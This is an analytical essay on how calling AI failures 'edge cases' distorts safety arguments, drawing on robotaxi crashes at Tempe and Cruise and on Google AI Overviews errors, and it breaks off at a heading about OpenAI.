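# How calling failures "edge cases" distorts arguments about AI safety

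## What people mean by an edge case

An edge case is a situation at the extreme of what a system's designers planned for, where the system fails or needs special treatment. The term comes from hardware and software testing, though engineers have not agreed on its meaning. Makers, critics and users of AI systems now apply it to almost any failure that looks unusual, from a robotaxi that misjudges a pedestrian to a chatbot that produces nonsense over an odd string of letters. Companies often use the term after something has gone wrong, so its meaning affects whether the failure should count against the claim that the system is safe.

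In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), the safety engineer Phil Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, amid reflections of red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. If the car fails to recognise the child, someone who calls this an edge case might mean that children dressed like this are rare, that the reflections pushed the camera to its limit, or that the developers had no such pictures in their training data. Each of these is a factual claim that needs its own evidence, and one can be true while the others are false. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system (the software that turns sensor data into objects) had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Such clothing is common enough on streets, but it was apparently missing from the training data, which included neither rain nor construction zones.

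The speaker may also mean that the failure doesn't matter much. Koopman complains that companies use the phrase this way, as a "deflection excuse" for an embarrassing news story. The claim that a failure doesn't matter much is a conclusion about safety, and it needs its own argument.

### Edges, corners, outliers and tails

Programmers use the term more narrowly to mean an input at a boundary, which may be the largest or smallest value a program accepts or the point where it switches from one behaviour to another. A booking system that fails only on 29 February has failed on an edge case. Testers check boundaries closely because some mistakes, such as writing "less than" instead of "at most", cause errors only there. An edge case in this sense need not be rare. An empty shopping basket is at the lower limit of what a shop's software handles, and every customer starts with one. On the road,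 an example is fog that reduces visibility to the minimum at which a camera still works. For a chatbot, an example is a conversation exactly as long as the longest text the model can take in.

A corner case is a combination of conditions that are each ordinary but rarely occur together. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives the example of an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Developers should expect each of these conditions, but they may never have seen all four at once. For a chatbot, a corner case might be a message in which a parent switches between Spanish and English, gives a child's weight in pounds and asks for a dose that the leaflet states in milligrams per kilogram.

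The online vocabulary of the British Standards Institution (BSI) shows how unsettled the terms "edge case" and "corner case" are. Its first entry for "edge case", from January 2020, required extreme or rare conditions that challenge the system's capabilities. By June of that year BSI had dropped the system from the definition, and BSI's *Edge case* (2022) still defines the term as a rare but plausible value of a single parameter. That definition doesn't depend on the car, so a metre of snow qualifies even if the car can handle it. The entries also differ on corner cases, which combine values of several parameters. BSI's *Corner case* (2020) requires the combination to be rare, whereas the note to the 2022 entry requires each value in the combination to be rare.

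An outlier is a single data point far from the others. Koopman's example is a frozen road, for a car whose training data cover only dry and wet roads. Glitch tokens are a similar case in chatbots. A language model reads text in tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Developers may build the vocabulary from one body of text and train the model on another, so a token frequent enough to enter the vocabulary may hardly occur in the training text. The model never properly learns what to do with that token, and *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes erratic or incoherent output whenever it appears. Researchers are still working on repairs, such as *GlitchPatch* (2026), which leaves the model unchanged.

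Outliers are one kind of out-of-distribution input, which is any input unlike the data developers trained the system on. The difference can be small. In Koopman's example, a road still damp after rain falls somewhere between dry and wet, and a car without data on damp roads may treat it arbitrarily as either. Out-of-distribution inputs can also be common. If developers collect driving data only on sunny days, the first ordinary rain will be out of distribution. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes a similar problem in language models, whose performance can drop abruptly when the text moves to highly specialised jargon or to a different language, which may have millions of speakers.

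It is often hard to say what lies outside a chatbot's training distribution, because the training text covers so much. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) gets a clean example by using a toy model trained only on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos, and then introducing typos into a chosen share of the words. Nobody can do this as cleanly with a large commercial model. *OODBench* (2026) reports that the boundary of the distribution also becomes ill-defined for models that handle both images and text. A company that blames a chatbot's failure on an out-of-distribution input is therefore making a claim that outsiders can seldom check and that the company itself may struggle to establish.

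"Long tail" describes a distribution of events rather than a single event. A distribution has a long (or heavy) tail when it contains a very large number of kinds of event, each rare, whose total frequency is not small. Koopman compares the problem to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets, which will probably not include the grand prize, even though that prize is the reason people play. In driving, severe crashes correspond to the grand prize. The tail also includes events that are merely odd, such as encountering the stop signs Koopman has seen at naval air stations, where drivers yield to crossing jet fighters.

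Birthdays are the clearest example for chatbots. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains that models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because the training data repeat it many times, while another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. A question about that person's birthday is still an ordinary one. It has the same form as the question about Einstein's, and a user would have no reason to expect a worse answer.

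These terms overlap with "edge case" but don't mean the same thing. An unusual object far from the road is an anomaly in the data, but *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) would not call it an edge case, because it creates no difficulty for the car.

### Three definitions

People in the field have known for some time that they mean different things by "edge case". *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (Kalisvaart, 2021), presented at a European workshop, listed several definitions side by side, and participants asked whether an edge case is always an accident and whether a cyberattack counts as one. The workshop proceedings (ARCADE, 2021) concluded that work on the terminology had to continue. Rahmani and colleagues later surveyed the research and still found no unified definition and no numerical threshold for "rare". They argue that any such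 threshold would depend on the system, its intended operating conditions and the regulations that apply to it.

Their working definition is based on that of Koopman, Kane and Black, for whom an edge case is a rare situation that "still needs specific design attention" if the vehicle is to deal with it safely. "Rare" is relative here. The situation happens often enough to be a problem once a full fleet is on the road, but it is missing from the design or the requirements. If the car can handle the combination of icy road, low sun, traffic and pedestrian without special design work, that combination is a corner case but not an edge case. An edge case also stops being one once engineers have identified and handled it, so calling a failure an edge case in this sense means that it still needs work.

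The 2019 text, however, uses the term more loosely than its definition. It counts a light haze that makes the perception software fail, although haze is not rare in most places and a human driver would find this one unremarkable. It also says that a situation is an edge case because it unexpectedly activates a defect. The emphasis was therefore already shifting in 2019 from how often a situation occurs to how the system responds to it.

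By 2026, Koopman has completed the shift to defining edge cases as whatever the training data under-represent or leave out. That includes common things, such as heavy parkas in summer, ice cream trucks in winter, and high-visibility vests when the developers avoided construction zones. It does not matter whether a person thinks the situation is rare or whether it is objectively common. Koopman openly concludes that a self-driving car that makes a mistake without an equipment defect has, by definition, encountered an edge case.

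Koopman expects objections to that last step, and there is a fair one. A car might have plenty of data on a situation and still get it wrong, because somebody labelled the data badly or wrote a poor rule into the planning software. If every such mistake counts as under-training, then any mistake would prove that the data were lacking, and no observation could show otherwise. The definition therefore seems too broad to explain why a car failed. But its breadth is useful in public argument. If nearly every driving error is an edge case, a company that says "it was an edge case" has said only that the car made an error, which neither distinguishes that error from others nor excuses it.

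Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, try to make the idea exact. They start from a target distribution, P_T, which covers all the driving situations the world might present. A sensor turns each situation into an observation x, such as a camera image, and each observation has a correct label y, such as a map of which pixels show road and which show people. Write D for the labelled observations in the training data and P_D for their distribution. A new observation x with label y is then a corner case if and only if

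P_D(x, y) ≈ 0.

In words, an image with a given label is a corner case if the training data give that combination practically no probability. The target distribution, which the training data are supposed to cover, is part of the set-up but not of the test. A situation can therefore be common on the road and still be a corner case. Conversely, a situation listed as an anomaly can be normal for a particular system. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an earlier catalogue lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some systems already on sale from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams.

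They distinguish two kinds of corner case. In a semantic corner case, the scene looks familiar overall but contains something the labels don't cover, such as an aeroplane. In a covariate corner case, the objects are familiar but the whole image has changed, as in fog. Neither kind has to be a combination of ordinary conditions, so "corner case" here means roughly what other researchers call an out-of-distribution input.

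Taken literally, the formula gives zero probability to every image outside a finite data set, even a dull one of an empty street. To apply the test, someone has to decide which images resemble each other and how little resemblance makes an image an edge case. Schmidt and colleagues estimate resemblance from distances or densities in a network's internal representation of the images, but somebody must choose the threshold. People can therefore disagree about whether a given failure qualifies.

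The three definitions differ most clearly after an attempted repair. Suppose the developers add pictures of children in yellow raincoats to the training data, but the car still misses such children. For Schmidt and colleagues, the situation is no longer a corner case, because the data now contain it. Koopman, Kane and Black would still call it an edge case, because nobody has yet dealt with it safely. On Koopman's later view, the continuing error shows that the car is still under-trained. Two people who agree on every fact about the car could therefore disagree about whether its latest failure was an edge case.

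### The terms that safety engineers use instead

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a safety standard for driving functions that work as built and still cause danger, does not list "edge case" among its definitions. It uses two terms that separate what happened on the road from what was wrong with the car. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. A functional insufficiency is the weakness that the condition activates. This weakness may lie in the specification, as when nobody provided for an uncommon road sign, or in technical performance, as when a sensor's range is too short. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, and the functional insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the perception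 software.

In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) trace what can happen after glare makes the camera software miss the vehicle in front. The tracking software usually compensates by using that vehicle's position from a moment earlier. If it does not, the car may brake too late, and whether anyone is hurt then depends on factors such as the distance between the vehicles.

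In the example of the child in the raincoat, the coat and the red reflections are the triggering condition. The insufficiency might be that the software has learned to treat anything yellow as a road sign, which is another of Koopman's examples. A road worker in a yellow jacket could trigger the same weakness on a dry afternoon. People who call the failure an edge case are usually thinking of the coat and the reflections, and don't describe the weakness.

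A few other terms recur in disputes over such failures. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as places, weather and speeds, in which a driving system is meant to work. The significance of a failure in snow depends on whether the maker has excluded snow from the domain. Zhang and colleagues know of no method for defining a domain completely, though, so the border can be vague. A disengagement occurs when a self-driving test car leaves autonomous mode or its safety driver takes over. Red-teaming, which is common with chatbots, is the deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave.

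A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965 and that researchers now propose it for the most advanced AI systems. It is also becoming an international requirement for driverless cars. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for these cars, which *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety-case approach. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and must keep monitoring and reporting how the cars perform on the road.

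## The argument that an edge case leaves a safety claim standing

A company that has called its system acceptably safe has to respond somehow when the system fails in public. If the company answers that the failure was an edge case and keeps its claim as it was, it relies on an argument with five premises, though it seldom states them all:

1. Rarity: the situation in which the system failed seldom arises.
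2. Small contribution: situations that seldom arise add little to the total harm.
3. Isolation: the failure is no guide to the system's ordinary performance.
4. Repair: the developers have fixed the failure, or will fix it.
5. Exclusion: people judging the system may therefore leave the failure out of the evidence.

Conclusion: the safety claim stands unchanged.

Evidence for one of these premises is not evidence for the others. Suppose someone goes through a year of street footage and finds almost no scenes like the one with the child in the yellow raincoat. That would show that such scenes are rare, but not whether the car hits the child when one occurs, whether it also misses road workers in yellow jackets, or whether retraining has helped. The other premises can also hold when a failure is common. A robotaxi that waits two seconds too long at every green light fails constantly but does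 almost no harm. A car that misreads one misprinted sign beside a busy motorway may have no other weakness, even if the fleet passes that sign every day. Developers can also repair a defect that affected every trip.

Even when the other four premises are true, and a failure was rare, minor, isolated and repaired, leaving it out still requires a separate argument. The failure happened, so a count that omits it is slightly too low. It is also evidence about the testing that missed it. Whether people may leave it out depends on the claim they are judging.

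Someone who says "it was an edge case" can suggest all five premises at once and, if challenged, defend only rarity, which is usually the easiest to make plausible. Koopman describes people posting fuller defences of robotaxi mistakes, saying that the situation was rare, that no harm was done, or that the cars are always improving, so this mistake shouldn't count. Readers can at least check these claims one at a time. For example, "no harm was done" describes a single event and doesn't establish small contribution, because the same mistake may cause harm next time. None of these defences mentions isolation, which people probably assume more often than they assert.

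### Google's AI Overviews in May 2024

In May 2024 Google brought AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. A language model writes these answers from web pages, and they appear above the ordinary search results. Users soon began sharing bad ones. BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* reported that the feature had suggested non-toxic glue for making cheese stick to pizza, and had said that geologists recommend eating one rock a day. Morris (2024), in *Google’s AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza*, traced the glue suggestion to an apparent joke on Reddit from 11 years earlier. Morris also described a less famous error. When asked which presidents had attended the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Google named several, including Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845 but was said to have graduated in 2005. The university's page was about alumni who shared presidents' names.

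A Google spokesperson quoted by Morris said that the examples were "generally very uncommon queries" and unrepresentative of most people's experiences. The spokesperson added that the vast majority of overviews gave high-quality information and that Google would use "these isolated examples" to refine its systems. Calling the queries uncommon is a claim of rarity. The remark about most people's experiences could mean that few people met such errors, which bears on small contribution, or that the errors were unlike the feature's usual work, which is isolation. The word "isolated" suggests isolation more directly, and the plan to refine the systems is a promise of future repair. The spokesperson gave no figures for any of this. Isolation and repair are also hard to reconcile, since engineers could learn little about the whole system from truly isolated examples.

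Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, then gave a fuller account in Google's *AI Overviews*. Reid had evidence that the question about how many rocks to eat was rare. Practically nobody had asked Google this before the screenshots spread, and readers could confirm it on Google Trends, which shows how popular a search has been. Reid called the problem a "data void", meaning a topic on which the web has little good material. The overview relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished.

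A data void is much weaker evidence that the error was isolated. If the feature takes satire at face value when it finds little else, it will presumably do so on other questions too, and Reid listed satire and nonsensical queries as an area that needed work. A data void also doesn't explain the other two errors. How to keep cheese on a pizza is an ordinary cooking question with plenty of serious advice online, and Reid attributed the glue answer to trolling on discussion forums. The university's page was accurate, but the model misread it. Reid acknowledged in general terms that misreadings occurred "in a small number of cases".

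Reid said Google had made more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries and less use of satire and forum posts. The company had looked for patterns in the failures and designed changes to help broad sets of queries, including ones it had not yet seen. That is a sensible way to repair a system, but it counts against the claim that the failures were isolated, because such a change helps an unseen query only if that query would have triggered the same weakness. Outsiders also had trouble confirming the repair. In June, *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) relayed a report that the glue answer had returned, now citing a news article about the original mistake. Fortune's reporters got no overview when they tried similar searches.

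Reid's one figure about harm was that Google had found violations of its content policies, which cover potentially harmful or obscene material, on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. This is some evidence that the failures contribute little to overall harm. But an answer can be wrong without breaking a content policy, as a false graduation date presumably is. The figure also isn't the chance that a user meets a harmful answer, because it gives a question typed once the same weight as one typed a million times. Reid gave no accuracy rate, saying only that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that shows key information from a web page.

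Neither statement openly excluded the failures. Reid rejected outright only faked screenshots, such as some about smoking in pregnancy, and was right to do so because those overviews had never appeared.

Even if Google could show that every viral example was rare, that would help its case less than it seems, because a search engine regularly has to answer queries it has never seen before. Google's John Mueller said that 15% of each day's queries are new to the company and that the share has held steady despite AI, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*. Google processes more than 5 trillion searches a year, as The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) reports, so roughly 2 billion queries a day are new.

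### Later measurements of accuracy

The spokesperson's remark about the "vast majority" of overviews concerned ordinary performance, which required separate measurement. Several groups measured it in 2026, but Google had changed the feature too much by then for their figures to establish how good it was in May 2024.

The start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times with SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of factual questions. According to the Times article, which The Star reprinted, the overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Google objected that the benchmark contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, replies that Google's models score within about 3% on Google's own corrected version. Webb also reports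 that, of the 1,609 overviews Oumi could assess with the newer model, only 39% gave the right answer and had every claim supported by the cited pages.

Rarity cannot excuse errors on popular searches, which Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, collected 7,583 overviews and checked 98,020 factual claims against the pages the overviews cited. They classed 11.0% of the claims as unsupported, including 2.7% that a cited page contradicted. An unsupported claim may still be true, and some support may have been in social media posts, which they did not collect. They concluded that the feature performs better than its critics often claim and worse than Google's public descriptions suggest.

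In the most recent measurement, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got an overview for 96.4% of them. A language model then graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy, losing most of the rest for missing content rather than false statements. A general check for factual errors passed 93.4% of the overviews it was applied to. But for 2,065 questions, the physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made at least one such claim. The questions were longer than typical searches, so this isn't the error rate that an average user meets, but these errors are hard to dismiss as oddities because physicians had anticipated them.

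### How mathematicians respond to counterexamples

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied a similar problem in mathematics, where a counterexample threatens a claim that people want to keep. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a class discussing Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces, the formula is

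V − E + F = 2.

For a cube, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. One counterexample, or "monster", mentioned in Campbell's *Grappling with Monsters* is a solid with a hole through it, like a picture frame. A frame with mitred joints has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. The class in Lakatos's dialogue could abandon the formula, which he calls surrender. A company does the same when it withdraws its safety claim, and it may lose a claim that was nearly right. Lakatos also describes several ways of saving the formula, and each has a counterpart in responses to AI failures.

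Monster-barring rejects a counterexample by redefining the term to exclude it, as in saying that a solid with a hole in it was never a real polyhedron. The counterpart here is to say that the query was never a real search. The Star describes a podcast host who published a made-up story about a hot-dog-eating contest and found a day later that Google ranked him first among tech journalists who compete at eating. Google's spokesperson said that most examples of such manipulation are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". A redefinition like this is honest if the company published it before the failure or admits that it has changed the claim. Either way, the claim covers less, and someone who seriously asks an odd question has no way of knowing that Google considers it unrealistic.

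Monster-adjustment means reinterpreting the counterexample until it fits. One of Kepler's star-shaped solids breaks the formula if its faces are counted as 12 pentagrams (12 − 30 + 12 = −6), but satisfies it if they are counted as 60 triangles (32 − 90 + 60 = 2). Similarly, Reid wrote that the overview about rocks "faithfully linked" to one of the few websites on the subject. The result was correct as a link, but the user had asked a question and was advised to eat rocks. The reinterpretation would be honest if Google promised only to relay what websites say, but then Google could not also promise accurate answers.

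In exception-barring, the mathematician accepts the counterexample and narrows the claim, either by listing exceptions one at a time or by retreating to a domain that seems safe, such as convex solids. A self-driving company does this when it excludes snow from the operational design domain. Google did it by restricting when overviews appear. Roytburg cites a marketing firm, BrightEdge, that measured a drop in their frequency from 84% to 15%, though Google disputed the sample. Exception-barring is honest if the company says where the new boundary lies and the product stays inside it. It reduces coverage, and since nobody has to find out why the failure happened, the boundary may be in the wrong place. Google's users can't see the boundary because, as Xu and colleagues point out, the company doesn't publish its criteria.

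Xu and colleagues also had an exception to deal with. The cited pages supported only 48% of claims in their climate category, mostly because the overviews took figures from live weather feeds and the pages had changed before the researchers captured them. They explained the cause, recalculated other affected categories without such queries, and kept the problematic claims in the overall figure of 11.0%, so readers can see how the exception affects the result.

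In lemma-incorporation, the mathematician looks for the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks. The proof in Lakatos's dialogue removes one face of the solid and stretches the rest flat, as if it were rubber. Nobody can flatten a picture frame this way, so the proof assumed something false of some polyhedra. The mathematician writes that assumption into the theorem, which now covers only solids that will flatten after losing a face.

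Google's reasoning contained similar assumptions. Reid wrote that Google built overviews to show only information that top web results support, so they generally don't make things up. This yields true answers only if the web pages are serious and the model reads them correctly. The answer about rocks failed the first condition, and the one about presidents failed the second. A claim that stated both conditions would be narrower and much easier to test. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes Lakatos's further advice to look for the same assumption in other proofs and recheck whatever people had deduced from the old conjecture. For a company, that would mean examining its other products that summarise web pages, and perhaps its old test results. Lemma-incorporation is the most informative of these responses and probably the most demanding. The company has to admit that its original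 claim was false as stated, and its engineers may still pick the wrong assumption, because a trained model has no proof they can inspect.

The comparison with mathematics is limited because one picture frame refutes a theorem about all polyhedra, while a claim that 91% of answers are correct already allows for errors. Someone defending that claim can count the glue answer among the other 9% and doesn't need to call it an edge case. A company is more tempted to use the label when it has claimed something stronger or has never given a rate.

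### When the argument is sound

The edge-case argument is sound when someone has established every premise about the failure and the safety claim is precise enough for readers to tell that the failure doesn't count against it. Suppose a railway company claims that the current version of its timetable chatbot gives a wrong departure time in fewer than one answer in 1,000. Before that version came out, a customer pasted in an old username, which happened to be a glitch token, and got gibberish. In the logs, this string appears in about one in 20 million customer messages, so the premise that the failure is rare is true.

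A model's vocabulary is finite, so the engineers test every token in it. They find 40 more that the model never learned. Ordinary timetable questions work as long as none of the 41 appears, which shows that the failure is isolated. The 41 tokens appear in only a handful of messages a year in total, and the gibberish is too obvious to send anyone to the wrong train, so the contribution to harm is small. The engineers then change the software to split these strings into shorter tokens that the model knows, and repeat the tests to confirm the repair. The company may now also exclude the old failure from the current version's error rate, because it did not occur in that version. But if the company claims that its testing before release was thorough, it may not leave the failure out.

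The example depends heavily on the vocabulary being finite. Nobody can list every satirical article on the web or everything a child might wear, so it is much harder to show that a failure in search results or cars is isolated and has been fixed.

Critics make the opposite mistake when they conclude from one absurd answer that a system is generally incompetent. A language model can repeat a Reddit joke about glue and then answer the next cooking question correctly. A human cook who recommended glue would probably be bad at the rest of the job, but a model's abilities need not go together in that way. The glue answer was also a selected example, because users shared the funniest results, some seem to have gone looking for them, and few would post a correct answer. In the sample that Xu and colleagues collected two years later, the cited pages supported every claim in 41.9% of the overviews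 the researchers could check, and 93% of the claims in the median overview.

Criticism based on a measured rate avoids this mistake but can make others. Webb reproduces a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus that compares AI search to a car that goes out of control 10% of the time. Marcus isn't generalising from one failure, but his comparison equates every wrong answer with losing control of a car. One of the errors in Oumi's test was a date for the opening of the Bob Marley museum that was a year out.

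## How rare a situation is depends on how it is described and counted

Someone who calls a failure rare puts it in a category and claims that events in that category seldom happen. But every event belongs to many categories. Suppose a robotaxi nearly hits a boy who is carrying a red kite across a road at 3.14 on a Tuesday afternoon. Probably no robotaxi has met exactly that situation before, but robotaxis meet children crossing roads every day. Both descriptions are true, and the situation is rare under the first and common under the second.

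Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of cases in which someone counts how often a thing happens, and the frequency depends on the group. An insurer can class a 40-year-old smoker who climbs mountains with 40-year-olds, with smokers or with climbers, and will get three different death rates. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's advice was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That may suit an insurer with millions of records, but after a failure it leaves a lot to whoever describes the event. Adding a detail can never make a class more frequent, since for any two features A and B

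P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

The same driving situation can be described so specifically that it has happened only once, or so broadly that it includes every time a car was on a road.

A better rule is to describe a failure using only the features that affect what the system should have done. One test is to change a feature and ask whether the right action would change too. The kite and the time of day make no difference to what the robotaxi should have done, so they don't belong in the description. The rule can also call for a narrower description. Koopman compares a person resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign with a construction worker holding up a portable one. In the first case the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on, but in the second it should wait until the worker turns the sign round. The right action depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground, so that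 small detail belongs in the description.

### The person crossing the road in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records that street lights lit the road. Police found five of the six nearest lights working. Describing the crash as a person walking a bicycle across an unlit road at night, away from a crosswalk, would make it sound unusual, but would also get the lighting wrong.

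The car's task was to avoid a person crossing the road in front of it, which is a common situation. The bicycle and the lack of a crosswalk don't change that task. A crosswalk affects who has the right of way, but a driver who sees someone in the road should brake either way. Darkness makes the task harder, but Uber had not restricted testing by lighting, so night driving was within the operational design domain.

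Even the narrower category of people crossing away from a crosswalk was probably not very unusual there. The nearest crosswalks were 380 feet to the north and 2,700 feet to the south, and the central reservation had a brick feature that looked like a path, although signs prohibited crossing. At the board's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in one day along about 500 feet of the road. A nearby musical event probably raised the count, and the board did not report how many of these people crossed. Still, a car driving the same loop all day would probably encounter some of them.

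The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". To predict where an object would go, it combined the object's past positions with a typical goal for that type of object, such as following the lane. But it discarded the past positions whenever the classification changed. So although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, the software kept treating her as a new object and predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber had designed it to do so out of worry about false alarms.

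Fortune (2019) quoted a finding by the board that the design had no "consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the final report, the software gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross, but only from their observed movement and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Koopman's *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality* (2019) argues that the crosswalk rule did not contribute to the death, because the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. That seems right, but the designers had still treated an everyday way of crossing the road as something the software need not expect until a pedestrian's movement suggested it.

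Losing the past positions could affect any object whose classification kept changing, so a description of the failure need not mention the bicycle. After the crash, Uber made the software keep those positions, and that repair is not specific to bicycles. The bicycle may still have confused the classifier. If so, it would be part of the triggering condition, and engineers would want to know how often that condition occurs.

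The software was only part of what went wrong. The board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Koopman points out that everyone should expect a test car to have defects, which is why it has a safety driver.

### Rare in the data, on the road, or to the people watching

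Even when people agree on how to describe a situation, they can mean three things by "rare". The situation may be rare in the training data, which affects what the system has learned. It may be rare in operation, which limits how often the system can fail in it. Or it may be rare in the sense that it would surprise an ordinary driver or user, which mostly affects how forgivable the failure looks. The edge-case argument's premise that the situation seldom arises is only about rarity in operation.

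Koopman's team found a failure involving people in bright yellow clothing, who were apparently rare in the training data but are not rare on the street and would not surprise a driver. Ed Olson, the head of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew nearly the reverse example, a person carrying a disco ball down the street. Drivers will rarely see this and would be startled by it, but Olson thinks that general-purpose vision software handles such objects fairly well. He is more worried about unusual human behaviour, which takes reasoning to handle.

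Companies also partly choose how often a situation appears in their training data. Tech Brew reports that the robotaxi company Motional finds less than 1% of its fleet's driving data helpful and has built a system to search for the useful parts. Companies also simulate dangerous weather and broken traffic equipment. A situation that a fleet encounters once a year can therefore appear thousands of times in training, while a dull but important one may hardly appear.

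How rare a situation is also depends on where and when it is counted. Koopman's local examples include students who run across a busy road from the bus a few minutes before university classes start. This hardly ever happens when averaged over a national fleet and a whole day, but someone who drives past the university at that time can expect it every weekday in term. Halloween, another of his examples, comes once a year, but it affects every car in a city on the same evening, and the date is known in advance.

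### From rates to counts

A rate that sounds tiny can produce frequent failures if a company runs enough trips. Let n be the number of trips in a week, p the chance that a given situation arises on a trip, and q the chance that the system fails when it does. The expected number of failures in a week is

N = n × p × q.

Suppose that p × q is one in a million and the fleet makes 500,000 trips a week. Then N is 0.5, so the company should expect one failure every two weeks, or 26 a year. A passenger who takes two trips a day for 50 years makes 36,500 trips and has less than a 4% chance of ever experiencing the failure. Passengers can therefore truthfully say that it almost never happens, even though the company's staff deal with it about twice a month. If the fleet grows tenfold and the software stays the same, the company should expect five failures a week.

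If failures average one a fortnight and occur independently, the chance of a fortnight with none is about 37%, so a fortnight without failures after a software update is little evidence that the update worked. The calculation also covers only one kind of failure, and it assumes that the situation arises by chance and that nobody is deliberately choosing the input.

### Cruise's estimate of one in 10 million to 100 million miles

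On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The car braked but still hit the pedestrian. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed that November, estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Fortune (2023) quoted Cruise as saying it wanted "to make these events even rarer".

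The recall covered 950 vehicles. If each drove 100 miles a day, Cruise's estimate would mean one such collision across the fleet every three and a half months at worst and one in almost three years at best. Cruise had planned to expand, which would have shortened both intervals.

Cruise did not state in the filing how many miles its cars had driven. The recalled software dated from October 2021 to October 2023. If all 950 cars had driven 100 miles every day for those two years, they would have covered about 69 million miles, and the real total was presumably much lower. If it was a tenth of that, 6.9 million miles, with one such crash, the standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from one crash every 1.2 million miles to one every 270 million. The highest rate in that range is about eight times the highest rate Cruise gave, so counting crashes could not have supported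 the estimate unless the fleet had driven much further.

Cruise had also used simulation and a broad review of its past driving data, which is a reasonable approach to a rare event. Simulation can help estimate q, the chance that the software responds wrongly when somebody is lying in front of the car, but establishing p, the chance that a car meets somebody in that position, requires data from real roads. Cruise published neither number, so outsiders can't tell which part of the estimate was weak. The tenfold range does at least show that the company was unsure.

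The filing also contains two descriptions of what went wrong. Cruise called the crash a "singular incident", which fits the unlucky sequence of two cars and one pedestrian. But it said the defect could arise after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. That category could also include someone who had tripped or collapsed. The *ODI Resume* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, covers a still broader category. It lists 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, of which five were collisions and three caused injury. In all five collisions, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian.

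Whether one event in 10 million to 100 million miles is rare also depends on the comparison. In his essay on Tempe, Koopman gives a rough figure of 500 million miles per pedestrian death for ordinary US cars. Cruise's estimated rate for this one defect is 5 to 50 times as high. Cruise was estimating a risk of serious injury, which is less grave than a death, so the two figures can't show whether its cars were worse than human drivers, but they make "even rarer" less reassuring. Cruise also had another recall for rare circumstances that year. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), it used the same phrase about a defect in predicting how articulated vehicles move. The combined risk from such defects has to be calculated separately.

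### What OpenAI meant by "extremely rare"

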